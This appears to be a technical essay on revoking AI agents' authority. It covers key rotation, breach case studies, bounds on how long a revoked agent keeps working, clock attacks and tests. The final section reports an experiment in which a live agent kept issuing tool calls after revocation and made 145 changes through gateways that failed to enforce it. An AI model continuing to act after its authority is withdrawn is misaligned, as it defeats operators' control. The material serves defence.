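The Update Framework is a specification for securing software updates, based partly on Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel's work on security flaws in Linux package managers. Much like an offline verifier, the program that installs updates has to replace the keys it trusts without being tricked into trusting an attacker's. A repository host could follow the specification's procedure for replacing keys to replace those behind agents' tokens.

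The main document, the root file, lists the public keys for each role, including the root role itself, and the number of signatures each role requires. It also has a version number and an expiry date. Suppose the host has version 1, which requires two root signatures, and receives version 2, which requires three. The host accepts version 2 only if at least two of version 1's root keys and at least three of version 2's have signed it. The new version number must also be exactly one higher than the host's current one.

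Signatures from the old keys show that people the host already trusts approved the change, and signatures from the new keys show that somebody controls those keys, so a mistake in copying a public key can't lock the company out.

A verifier that has been out of contact has to catch up one version at a time. If it has version 4 when its link returns and the current version is 7, it downloads files 5, 6 and 7 in order and checks each against the one before. It accepts the intermediate files even if they have expired, but the last one must be current. An attacker who withholds new files can keep the verifier on an old version only until that version expires.

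Because of this chain of versions, retired keys still need protection. A thief who obtained two of version 1's root keys years later could sign a false version 2 and show it to any verifier that still had version 1. The false file would have a new expiry date, so it would look current. Staff should therefore destroy retired private keys once they no longer need them.

An attacker who steals the keys for The Update Framework's status files could raise the files' version numbers so far that clients would reject every genuine file, as with Legant's deny lists. Replacing the keys alone would not fix this. When the root file replaces those keys, clients therefore also delete their stored copies of the files and the version numbers, so they can accept lower numbers again. A host that replaces a deny list key should do the same.

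If a thief obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, no message signed with those keys can fix the problem, because the thief can sign equally valid ones. The Update Framework then requires the root keys to be replaced "out-of-band", by a route that doesn't depend on them. For example, a technician could visit each site, or the verifier's software supplier could send an update signed with the supplier's own key.

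### The recovery sequence

The operator first disconnects the authorization server and copies its logs. If the company has offline root keys that the thief hasn't reached, it then sends the following messages.

| Step | Message | Who must sign it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop trusting the stolen issuing key | A threshold of root keys, or the revocation-only key |
| 2 | Trust the new issuing key | A threshold of root keys |
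| 3 | Use this new deny list | The deny list key, newly certified by the root keys if the thief could have used the old one |
| 4 | New root tokens for the orchestrating agents | The new issuing key |
| 5 | New tokens for their helpers | Each parent agent, with its own key |
| 6 | Confirmation that the old key is gone | Each verifier, with its own key |

The emergency secret can replace the signature in step 1. Steps 1 and 2 can share one root file, but the company shouldn't delay step 1 while it sets up a clean server for step 2. Unless the company has a standby key, none of its agents can work until it has finished step 4. In step 4, the new server must not accept an old root token as proof that an agent is entitled to a new one, because the thief may have signed the old token. The server can instead check the agent's own key against records from outside the compromised server.

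Step 5 is necessary because the parent hash ties each helper's token to its parent's old one.

Verifiers also have to end any sessions they opened using old tokens, and search for queued work that they accepted from the thief. The confirmations in step 6 show the operator which verifiers are still exposed. A ship without a link can't send a confirmation, so the operator should assume that it still trusts the stolen key until any certificate for that key expires.

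### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company whose certificates browsers accepted as proof of a website's identity. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces the break-in that destroyed the company. The investigators worked for the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government.

An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. A routine check on 19 July found certificates that didn't match the company's administrative records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, revoked more as it discovered them over the following days, and by the end of July believed it had contained the problem. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not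 immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Attackers used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Heavy use began on 4 August. The interception became public on 28 August, after Chrome, which made extra checks on Google's own certificates, warned a user in Iran. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it had discovered the intrusion.

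DigiNotar treated a compromised issuer as a set of bad certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but couldn't establish that the list was complete, because the intruder controlled the servers that held the logs and had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar's online status server made this worse because it returned "good" for any serial number it didn't recognise, as the standard then prescribed. It returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate.

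On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule, and the server began to report every serial number missing from the administrative records as revoked. This was a late use of the independent record of issuance described above. However, Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder might have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and validity dates, changing only the public key and its identifier. A check of serial numbers alone would pass such a copy, so they considered it impossible to rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, whatever its date.

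Browser makers, rather than DigiNotar, ended trust in the company's keys. After the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers that hadn't already removed the keys did so. This was an out-of-band replacement, delivered by parties whose own keys the intruder hadn't compromised. Honest customers, including Dutch public services, had to find new certificates. The government certificates weren't revoked until 28 September, when DigiNotar was already bankrupt.

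The DigiNotar case also supports keeping root keys offline. The company stored its private keys in protected hardware, but the intruder could use any key that staff had activated with a smartcard. The card that activated the keys for one group of payment certificates reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in. If so, the intruder couldn't have used those keys, despite controlling the server that managed them.

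Short-lived signing keys would probably have helped too. The last traces of the intruder on DigiNotar's network date from 24 July. If each signing key had lasted a week and no certificate could outlive its key, all the false certificates would have expired by about the end of July, before the mass interception began. Website owners in 2011 would have struggled to replace their certificates every week, but agents that already renew their tokens every few minutes could easily work with weekly signing keys.

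### Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

In May 2023, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email using tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, links the group to China. The group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

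Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff still rotated the keys for its consumer login system by hand, and Microsoft stopped rotating them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. No alarm warned anyone about the key's age. The Cyber Safety Review Board concludes that the key wouldn't have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand or had finished automating the process. An issuer that finds rotation risky will tend to postpone it, so agent operators need to automate and practise it before an emergency.

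The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion and reported it on 16 June. The Board says that the key was invalidated on 24 June, 40 days after the first known access, but also that Microsoft didn't establish that the intruders were forging tokens until around 26 June. By 27 June Microsoft had also cleared cached data from other systems to invalidate credentials derived from the key. The intruders switched almost immediately to phishing, which suggests that removing the key worked. Its removal also made the investigation easier, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key and any new token signed with it had to come from the intruders.

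A rule based on the date of the theft would have failed here. When the Board reported, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. The Board recommends keeping logs of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires.

The Board also recommends automated rotation, for example every month, and a database of issued tokens that services check on each use. A service that checks the database can refuse a forged token even if its signature is valid. Google had already adopted this method for much of its own login system. But the Board notes that the database method isn't possible for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. The repository host is likewise an outside service relying on the company's issuer, so it would need signed receipts or a stored list of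 hashes instead.

Microsoft had meant the stolen key to sign tokens only for consumer accounts, but the intruders used it to get into business email. The company published its consumer and business keys in one combined list, and its software libraries didn't properly distinguish between them, so the business email service accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. A repository host that stores a trust anchor for each of a thousand companies could make the same mistake by accepting a token that matches any anchor. One stolen key would then open every customer's repositories. The host has to record which company each anchor belongs to, and refuse a root token that grants access to another company's files.

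## How to state and test a freshness bound

Expiry, heartbeats and deny lists each limit how long a revoked agent can keep working. An operator has to turn those limits into one figure that other people can rely on. A freshness bound is that figure together with the conditions under which it holds. It is a promise about the last acceptance by any covered verifier, measured from the revocation decision. If the operator decides at time r, and verifier v accepts its last action under the revoked capability at time aᵥ, the exposure window is

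W = the largest value of aᵥ − r among the covered verifiers,

and a bound B promises that W ≤ B.

*A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) summarises an essay in which Michał Piszczek proposed a similar measure, Revocation Completion Time. Users of the measure have to name the gateways, services and connection types it covers, because covering 99% of them is a failure if the missing 1% is the payments service. Piszczek's sample target is that 99% of revocations take effect within five seconds, for privileged writes in every region the company runs. This target is useful, but it isn't a bound, because the other 1% of revocations may take any length of time.

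"Acceptance" has to cover every action, not only every token check. Some services check a token when an agent opens a connection and then accept commands on that connection without checking again. If a service refuses the revoked token after 70 seconds but lets existing connections run for ten minutes, it may accept its last command 670 seconds after the decision to revoke.

### Deriving the bound for a deny list

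Suppose the verifiers check a signed deny list and fail closed. Four quantities determine the bound:

- R is the time left on the agent's token when the operator decides to revoke it.
- P is the publication delay, the longest time between the decision and the point from which every list the issuer signs includes the new entry.
- A is the maximum list age, counted from the time the issuer signed the list.
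- ε is the clock skew, the largest difference between a verifier's clock and the clock of anyone who signs tokens or lists.

The issuer signs its last list without the entry no later than r + P. A verifier may use that list until its own clock shows that A has passed since the signing. If the clock is behind by ε, this happens by r + P + A + ε. After that, the verifier refuses the agent because it has either a newer list, which includes the entry, or no usable list.

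The token also expires at r + R, or at r + R + ε by a slow clock. The verifier refuses the agent as soon as it reaches either limit, so

W ≤ min(R, P + A) + ε.

If the verifier fails open, an attacker who blocks the list removes the first limit. Only expiry is left:

W ≤ R + ε.

The polling interval, which appears in neither formula, determines the usual delay, while the maximum list age determines the guaranteed one. A host that polls every ten seconds will normally refuse a revoked agent within about 15 seconds if publication takes five. The maximum age has to be well above ten seconds, though, or one failed download would stop every honest agent.

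Both formulas assume that nobody renews the agent's token after the decision to revoke it. If the revocation takes ten seconds to reach the orchestrating agent, the orchestrating agent may sign another token with a full lifetime before then, and the fail-open bound grows by ten seconds. The problem is worse for the fail-closed bound because the new token's identifier isn't on the revocation list. The operator can avoid this by listing the agent's key instead of a single token.

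### One incident in numbers

Suppose the coding agent uses 300-second tokens and renews one just before the operator revokes its authority at 09:10:00. The issuer publishes within 5 seconds, the repository host accepts lists up to 60 seconds old, and the clocks agree to within 5 seconds. An attacker cuts the host off from new lists.

The last list without the agent's entry dates from just before 09:10:05. The host uses it until its own clock shows 09:11:05, which may be 09:11:10 by the issuer's clock. If the host fails open, it accepts the agent until the token expires at 09:15:00, or until 09:15:05 if its clock is slow.

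| | Host fails closed | Host fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | min(300, 5 + 60) + 5 | 300 + 5 |
| Longest exposure | 70 seconds | 305 seconds |
| Last possible acceptance | 09:11:10 | 09:15:05 |
| Actions at two a second | 140 | 610 |

The setting worth changing is the one that determines the smaller term. Cutting the token lifetime from 300 seconds to 120 would leave the fail-closed bound at 70 seconds, because the list takes effect first. With 60-second tokens, the bound would be 65 seconds whether the host failed open or closed, so the list would add nothing to the guarantee. Halving the maximum list age to 30 seconds would reduce the fail-closed bound to 40 seconds, but a 30-second outage of the list server could then stop every agent.

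The number of actions usually matters more than the number of seconds. Piszczek multiplies the completion time by the rate of accepted actions and by their average irreversible impact. If nobody can estimate the impact honestly, the product of the first two terms still gives the number of actions at risk. Faster notices reduce this number but don't bring it to zero. In Parakhin's simulation, 500 calls still got through when the issuer sent revocations immediately, because each notice took five time steps to arrive and the agent made 100 calls per step.

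The figure of 140 actions is a bound only if the host enforces the rate. If two actions a second is only how fast the coding agent has worked so far, a hijacked agent could switch to 50 a second and take 3,500 actions in the same 70 seconds. Like a call budget, the rate limit has to cover all the verifiers together. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues had to build separate mechanisms to enforce use limits across a distributed system. Those mechanisms also keep a failure from using up a credential.

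### Time before the decision and after the last acceptance

The damage starts before the operator decides to revoke. If the coding agent began overwriting pages at 09:06:00, it had time for 480 actions in the four minutes before the decision, over three times as many as the fail-closed host allows afterwards.

The effects can also continue after the last acceptance. If each accepted write starts a rebuild of the website that takes 90 seconds, a write that the host accepts at 09:11:10 changes the public site at 09:12:40. With D for the detection time and F for the time that accepted work takes to finish, the whole incident lasts at most

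D + W + F = 240 + 70 + 90 = 400 seconds.

If the host fails open, the total is 635 seconds. The agent takes up to 620 actions in the first case and 1,090 in the second.

An operator should report the three parts separately because different people control them. Better monitoring shortens D, the issuer and the host determine W, and a check at the moment of commitment can stop some of the work in F. Separate figures also help the operator decide where to focus. In this incident, noticing the problem one minute earlier would prevent 120 actions, while halving the maximum list age would prevent 60.

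### The separate bound for a stolen issuer key

These figures don't apply if a thief has the issuer's private key, because R and A don't limit someone who can keep signing new root tokens. The exposure ends when verifiers stop trusting the key.

Suppose the issuing key has a certificate from an offline root key, and each verifier stores a signed list of trusted keys. Let S be the time left on the certificate, Pₖ the time needed to publish a key's removal, and K the maximum age of the stored key list. If verifiers fail closed when that list is too old, then

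W(key) ≤ min(S, Pₖ + K) + ε.

The bound is 24 hours and ten seconds when a certificate has a week left, stored keys have a maximum age of 24 hours, and publication and skew add five seconds each. A company that advertised its 70-second figure without mentioning this case would understate the bound by a factor of more than 1,200. If verifiers keep using an old key list when they can't refresh it, only the certificate's expiry still applies, so the bound becomes a week. With no certificate and no maximum age, there is no bound.

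The formula works only if someone other than the thief controls the key that signs the list of trusted keys. It also gives no useful count of actions, because the thief isn't confined to one agent, one set of permissions or one agent's rate limit.

Deochake's heartbeat bound likewise excludes a compromised root authority.

### Who should set the limit

Someone has to decide the maximum acceptable age of a deny list, such as 60 seconds. In *Recent-secure authentication*, Stubblebine (1995) introduced that term for authentication that enforces such a limit. A later patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, gives an example. A user named John has a long-term identity certificate requiring any evidence of his current status to be at most 20 minutes old. A revocation authority signs a statement at 09:30 that John's status is "OK" and another at 10:00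 that it is "NOT OK". At 10:15 John asks a file server for access and presents the 09:30 statement. The server finds that this statement is 45 minutes old, fetches the 10:00 one and refuses access.

In this example the limit comes from the certificate, so the issuing side chose it. Rivest would leave the choice to the accepting party, which bears the risk. This is fairly close to Stubblebine's position, which allows any authority to specify the limit and defines an authority as "an entity who assumes risk".

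With agents, several parties may bear the risk. If the coding agent defaces the website, the company suffers most of the loss, even though the repository host decided to accept the write. In that case, Rivest's rule would leave the company dependent on a limit chosen by a host with less to lose. If the agent instead overloads the host's servers, the host and its other customers suffer.

The verifier can resolve this by applying the strictest limit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a paper from the company ChainIT about authorising payments, use such a rule. A verifier may rely on stored status information only if

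current time − time of signing ≤ min(limit for the risk tier, limit in the authority policy).

The company could put a 60-second limit in its root token, while the host sets 300 seconds for reads and 30 for deletions. The host would then require a revocation list at most 60 seconds old for a read and 30 for a deletion. An agent that passes on its authority could shorten the limit in the new token but not lengthen it, because a child token never permits more than its parent.

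### Slow, fast and missing clocks

The bound depends on clocks that agree to within five seconds. Stubblebine warned that relying on synchronised clocks exposes a system to clock failures, and that designers need to examine this assumption carefully. Yahalom also found, in *Secure Timeliness* (1994), that relying on closely synchronised clocks may introduce security flaws.

A slow clock at the verifier is the dangerous case because it makes tokens and lists look newer than they are. If the host's clock is ten minutes slow, the fail-closed bound in the incident rises from 70 to 665 seconds, and the fail-open bound rises from 305 to 900 seconds. If the clock stops, neither limit ever takes effect. A fast clock at the issuer causes the same problem, because the issuer stamps its lists with future times and verifiers keep them too long.

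The host can detect that its clock is slow when a list arrives. If its clock shows 09:10 and the list has a genuine signature dated 09:20, at least one of the two clocks must be wrong. The host should then refuse sensitive actions and alert somebody. It can also store the latest signed time it has seen and reject any clock reading before that. These precautions fail if an attacker both slows the clock and blocks new lists. The agents' proofs of possession don't help either, because a hijacked agent can date its proofs to match the host's clock.

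A fast clock on the verifying host can make it refuse valid requests, though it doesn't lengthen the exposure. If the clock is more than 60 seconds fast, every new deny list looks too old when it arrives, and a host that fails closed refuses every request. If the clock is five minutes fast, every 300-second token seems to have expired by the time the agent receives it. An attacker who can move the clock forward can therefore shut down a site without stealing any keys.

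Some verifiers have no reliable clock. A controller in the air-gapped plant may lose power and restart with its factory date. If it checks only expiry times, it will accept every token that has expired since that date. Niyikiza's draft rejects tokens issued more than 30 seconds in the future. A rule like that would make the controller refuse all of these tokens, which is safer but leaves the plant without working agents until somebody sets the clock.

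If the controller has a timer, it can use a nonce, a random number used only once, instead of the date. The controller creates the nonce and starts the timer. A maintenance agent takes the nonce to the issuer, which checks the agent's authority and signs a statement containing the nonce and the result. The issuer can't have signed the statement before the controller created the nonce, so the statement is no older than the timer's reading. If the controller accepts the statement until the timer reaches ten minutes and the issuer takes up to five seconds to register a revocation, the bound is 605 seconds. Clock skew doesn't affect the bound because no step compares two clocks, but the timer still has to run at the right speed. The issuer also has to check the token's expiry because the controller can't.

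This requires an extra exchange of messages. Yahalom developed a method for calculating the overhead and found that it may be insignificant for protocols that authenticate parties across several organisations. If an agent acts many times a second, one exchange can cover all its actions until the timer runs out.

Sequence numbers and epochs establish the order of events but not their age.

| Method | What the verifier can establish without a clock | What it can't establish |
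|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | This list is no older than the last one it stored | Whether somebody is withholding a newer list |
| Nonce | The issuer signed this statement after the verifier created the number | Anything, if no message can reach the issuer and return |
| Epoch | This token predates a change the verifier knows about | Whether the issuer has since started another epoch |

*PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, combines several of these methods. Its verifier rejects an authorisation that refers to an old sequence number or an outdated state, and accepts each authorisation only once. But an epoch in *PACE* fixes only the configuration, so other parts of the system can change within the same epoch.

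A change to the target can also be confused with a change to the agent's authority. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) ties each grant to the current revision of its resource and treats revocation as a separate condition. If the coding agent has permission to edit revision 17 of a page and somebody else saves revision 18, the permission is out of date although nobody has revoked it. If the operator revokes the permission while the page is still at revision 17, a revision check won't detect the revocation, so the host needs to check both the revision and whether the permission has been revoked.

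### A reusable statement

A freshness bound is only useful to other people if they can tell when it applies. Six items are enough to show this, and for the coding agent's writes they might read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Event covered | An operator revokes one agent's authority. Time starts when the company's console records the command. |
| Verifiers covered | The repository host's write service in each region, listed by name |
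| Maximum time | 70 seconds until the last accepted write |
| Assumptions | The issuer publishes a new list within 5 seconds. Clocks agree to within 5 seconds. The list names the agent's key, and the agent can't obtain a token for another key. |
| Behaviour when data are stale | The host refuses all writes once its list is more than 60 seconds old. |
| Exclusions | Stolen issuer or list keys, the time needed to notice a problem, and work the host has already accepted |

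Omitting any of these items would make the number misleading. Without the second, for example, a new service that accepts the company's tokens but never downloads the list would seem to be covered. The operator needs the fifth to know what an outage will do, because the rule that limits the exposure to 70 seconds also stops every honest agent after about a minute without a new list.

A stated freshness bound needs a version and an owner, because any change to a token lifetime, a polling rule or a list of services can make it false. Lane makes this point about a German government architecture that synchronises its decision servers by polling. The polling interval limits how long an old permission stays usable, so Lane argues that the architects should record it as a security setting rather than a performance setting.

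### Low-risk reads and irreversible payments

One bound rarely suits everything an agent does. The coding agent's reads of public documentation and the purchasing agent's payments need different ones.

| Item | Reads of public documentation | Irreversible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Stored deny list | Query to the issuer before each payment |
| Maximum time | 305 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Main assumption | Nobody renews the token | The service commits within 2 seconds of sending its query |
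| Without current data | Accept until the token expires | Refuse |
| Main exclusion | Copies the agent has already made | Payments the service has already committed |

The three-second figure assumes that a revocation takes up to one second to reach the issuer's database. If the issuer answers that the agent still has authority, the revocation can't have been in the database yet, so the operator decided to revoke at most one second before the answer. The payment service commits within two seconds of its query, so it commits at most two seconds after the answer and three seconds after the operator's decision. The service measures its two seconds with its own timer, so clock skew doesn't affect the bound.

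Failing open is reasonable for the documentation, because the agent could read the same pages without a token, but it would not be reasonable for customer records. Parakhin points out that revoking a credential doesn't revoke knowledge, so an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents. Reading confidential data is therefore irreversible and belongs in the same category as the payments.

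Several designs sort actions by risk. Blackburn and colleagues describe three illustrative tiers. A small, reversible payment to a known recipient needs only a signed status snapshot no older than the maximum approved age. An ordinary payment to a supplier needs a more recent snapshot, and also a live check if the snapshot is near its age limit or the evidence has changed. A payment that is large, irreversible or to a new recipient always needs a live check.

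*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 12 December 2026, also defines three tiers. In the lowest, verifiers use a revocation list that the registry must update within 15 minutes. In the two higher tiers, verifiers must perform a live check for every interaction and refuse the request if the check fails. The riskiest permission an agent requests determines its tier, and choosing a lower tier for speed or availability counts as a misconfiguration. This rule is valuable because a service under pressure to stay online has a reason to relabel its payments as low-risk.

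By this formula, a list in the lowest tier that may be 15 minutes old doesn't improve the guarantee for five-minute tokens, because they always expire first. The list helps only with tokens that last longer than its maximum allowed age.

Metzger (2010), in *Five Theses on Security Protocols*, would reject the middle ground between online and offline checking. Metzger argues that a verifier that can check online could ask a database whether the key's holder may act, so it doesn't need a long-lived signed certificate. If the verifier can't check online, Metzger considers such a certificate unacceptable because there is no practical way to revoke it. The argument is persuasive for irreversible payments, which depend on a live answer, but less so for the repository host, which can't contact the issuer on every write but can download a list every ten seconds. A signed token with a maximum list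 age gives that host a 70-second bound, an option Metzger's two cases leave out.

Verifiers in the same system can follow different rules. Legant lets each verifier choose whether to query a database on every call, use the signed list, or rely on expiry alone. A verifier that queries the database refuses a token if the database doesn't recognise it or can't be reached.

### Testing the bound

A test of a freshness bound has to try to violate it. In Piszczek's method, the tester first uses a working credential through every region and service that the bound covers, then revokes it and keeps sending requests until every path rejects them. The tester next checks anything the credential may have created, such as delegated tokens, open connections and queued jobs, then repeats the procedure while delaying messages, restarting services, changing clocks and taking the deny list offline.

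For the repository host, the formula predicts the result of each test.

| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Revokes the agent and changes nothing else | Last acceptance within about 15 seconds |
| Partition | Blocks every list that contains the new entry | Last acceptance within 65 seconds |
| Partition with a slow clock | Also sets the host's clock 5 seconds slow | Last acceptance within 70 seconds |
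| Clock outside the assumption | Sets the clock 60 seconds slow but delivers new lists | The host detects the difference and raises an alarm |
| Replay | Answers every poll with the last list before the revocation | Last acceptance within 65 seconds |
| Replay after a restart | Restarts the host first, so that it may lose its stored version number | Last acceptance within 65 seconds |

The two replay tests would reveal a host that counts a list's age from when it was downloaded instead of when it was signed. Such a host would keep accepting the agent until its token expired.

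Timing can make a faulty system pass. Suppose the bound is 60 seconds and the host's list is already 50 seconds old when the tester blocks delivery. A correct host should refuse everything about ten seconds later. A host that mistakenly allows lists to be 100 seconds old would refuse everything after about 50 seconds, which still appears to meet the bound if the tester counts from the block. The tester should therefore block delivery just after the host has received a new list. The revoked agent also needs a freshly issued token, because an old one might expire during the test and make a broken list check look successful.

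A second, unrevoked agent helps to interpret the refusals. Under normal delivery, the host should refuse the first agent and keep accepting the second. If it refuses both, the list may be stale or the whole service may have failed. During the partition, a host that fails closed should refuse both.

The interval between requests limits the precision of the measurement. If a tester sends one request a second, the verifier could still accept a request almost a second after the last observed acceptance. The tester should report the longest time rather than the average, because an attacker needs only the slowest path. A single acceptance after 71 seconds disproves the bound if the assumptions held, but a test can't prove the bound, because a worse combination of delays may exist.

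Real incidents can also help test the bound if verifiers keep suitable records. Blackburn and colleagues recommend that, for every decision, the verifier record which status snapshot it used, when it evaluated it, how old a snapshot it could accept and why. The operator can then find the last time a verifier accepted a capability after its revocation and check whether that was within the promised bound.

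### An acknowledged revocation is not an enforced one

A server's reply to a revocation request shows very little about whether the revocation has taken effect, though operators often judge by it. As Lane explains, the OAuth standard for revoking tokens deliberately requires the same success code for a token that never existed as for a valid one, and it allows some servers to learn of a revocation later than others.

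Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured what a successful reply can hide. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues a signed notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked authority.
6. No action under that authority takes effect during a stated period.

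The paper's main experiment used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways that controlled access to a file service and a database. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each of which was meant to forward it to four gateways. In the faulty condition, a network rule blocked the second receiver from reaching its gateways. Everything else kept working, including the connections that agents used to make calls.

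The second receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so Keycloak had no sign of a problem, but the receiver's four gateways kept accepting calls. Of the 225 test calls made after each revocation, 112 took effect, and this count was the same in all 30 repetitions. When the researchers removed the fault, all eight gateways refused every call. A second set of 16 machines gave identical results.

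The researchers counted the files and database rows that the calls created instead of relying on the gateways' replies, so the result is strong evidence that the gap is real. The share of about 50% doesn't measure how often the gap occurs, because it follows from assigning half the gateways to the blocked receiver.

They also tested a live agent, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks, and revoked its authority after its first tool call. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes. Refusals seem to have reduced the agent's further attempts, so a test that counts only attempted calls could underestimate what an agent does when nothing stops it. The agent completed few of its tasks, so these figures describe its attempts rather than useful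 work.

Keycloak also lets receivers poll for notices, but polling alone doesn't ensure that gateways enforce them. Once a receiver acknowledges a notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and stops offering it. The sender would have to keep the notice pending until the gateways confirmed enforcement. Missed updates are easier to recover from with a complete deny list, because each new list repeats every current entry and a host that missed one can catch up with the next.

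Liu and colleagues prove that no monitoring rule can reliably confirm enforcement from the first four stages alone. Two revocations can produce identical evidence through those stages even when every gateway enforces one and a single gateway fails to enforce the other. Their monitor therefore waits for a signed receipt from each gateway and for separate evidence that no forbidden action took effect. It reports success only for the gateways, calls and period that the operator registered in advance, and a late receipt doesn't erase an earlier violation. In eight test cases, a rule based on the receiver's storage wrongly reported success seven times. A rule based on the gateways' receipts did so five times, partly because it didn't account for actions that had already taken effect. The monitor made no errors, though the researchers designed both it and the cases.

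The proof allows an exception for gateways that fail closed, which is where a freshness bound helps. The gateways in the experiment kept using their stored permissions when no update arrived. With a 60-second maximum list age, they would have stopped by themselves. An operator who revokes the coding agent's authority at 09:10:00 and receives an acknowledgement two seconds later should still treat the agent as active. Receipts from every listed gateway can show sooner that they now refuse the agent. If a receipt is missing, the operator has to wait until 09:11:10, and can rely on that time only if the gateway's clock and fail-closed rule work as assumed in the statement.
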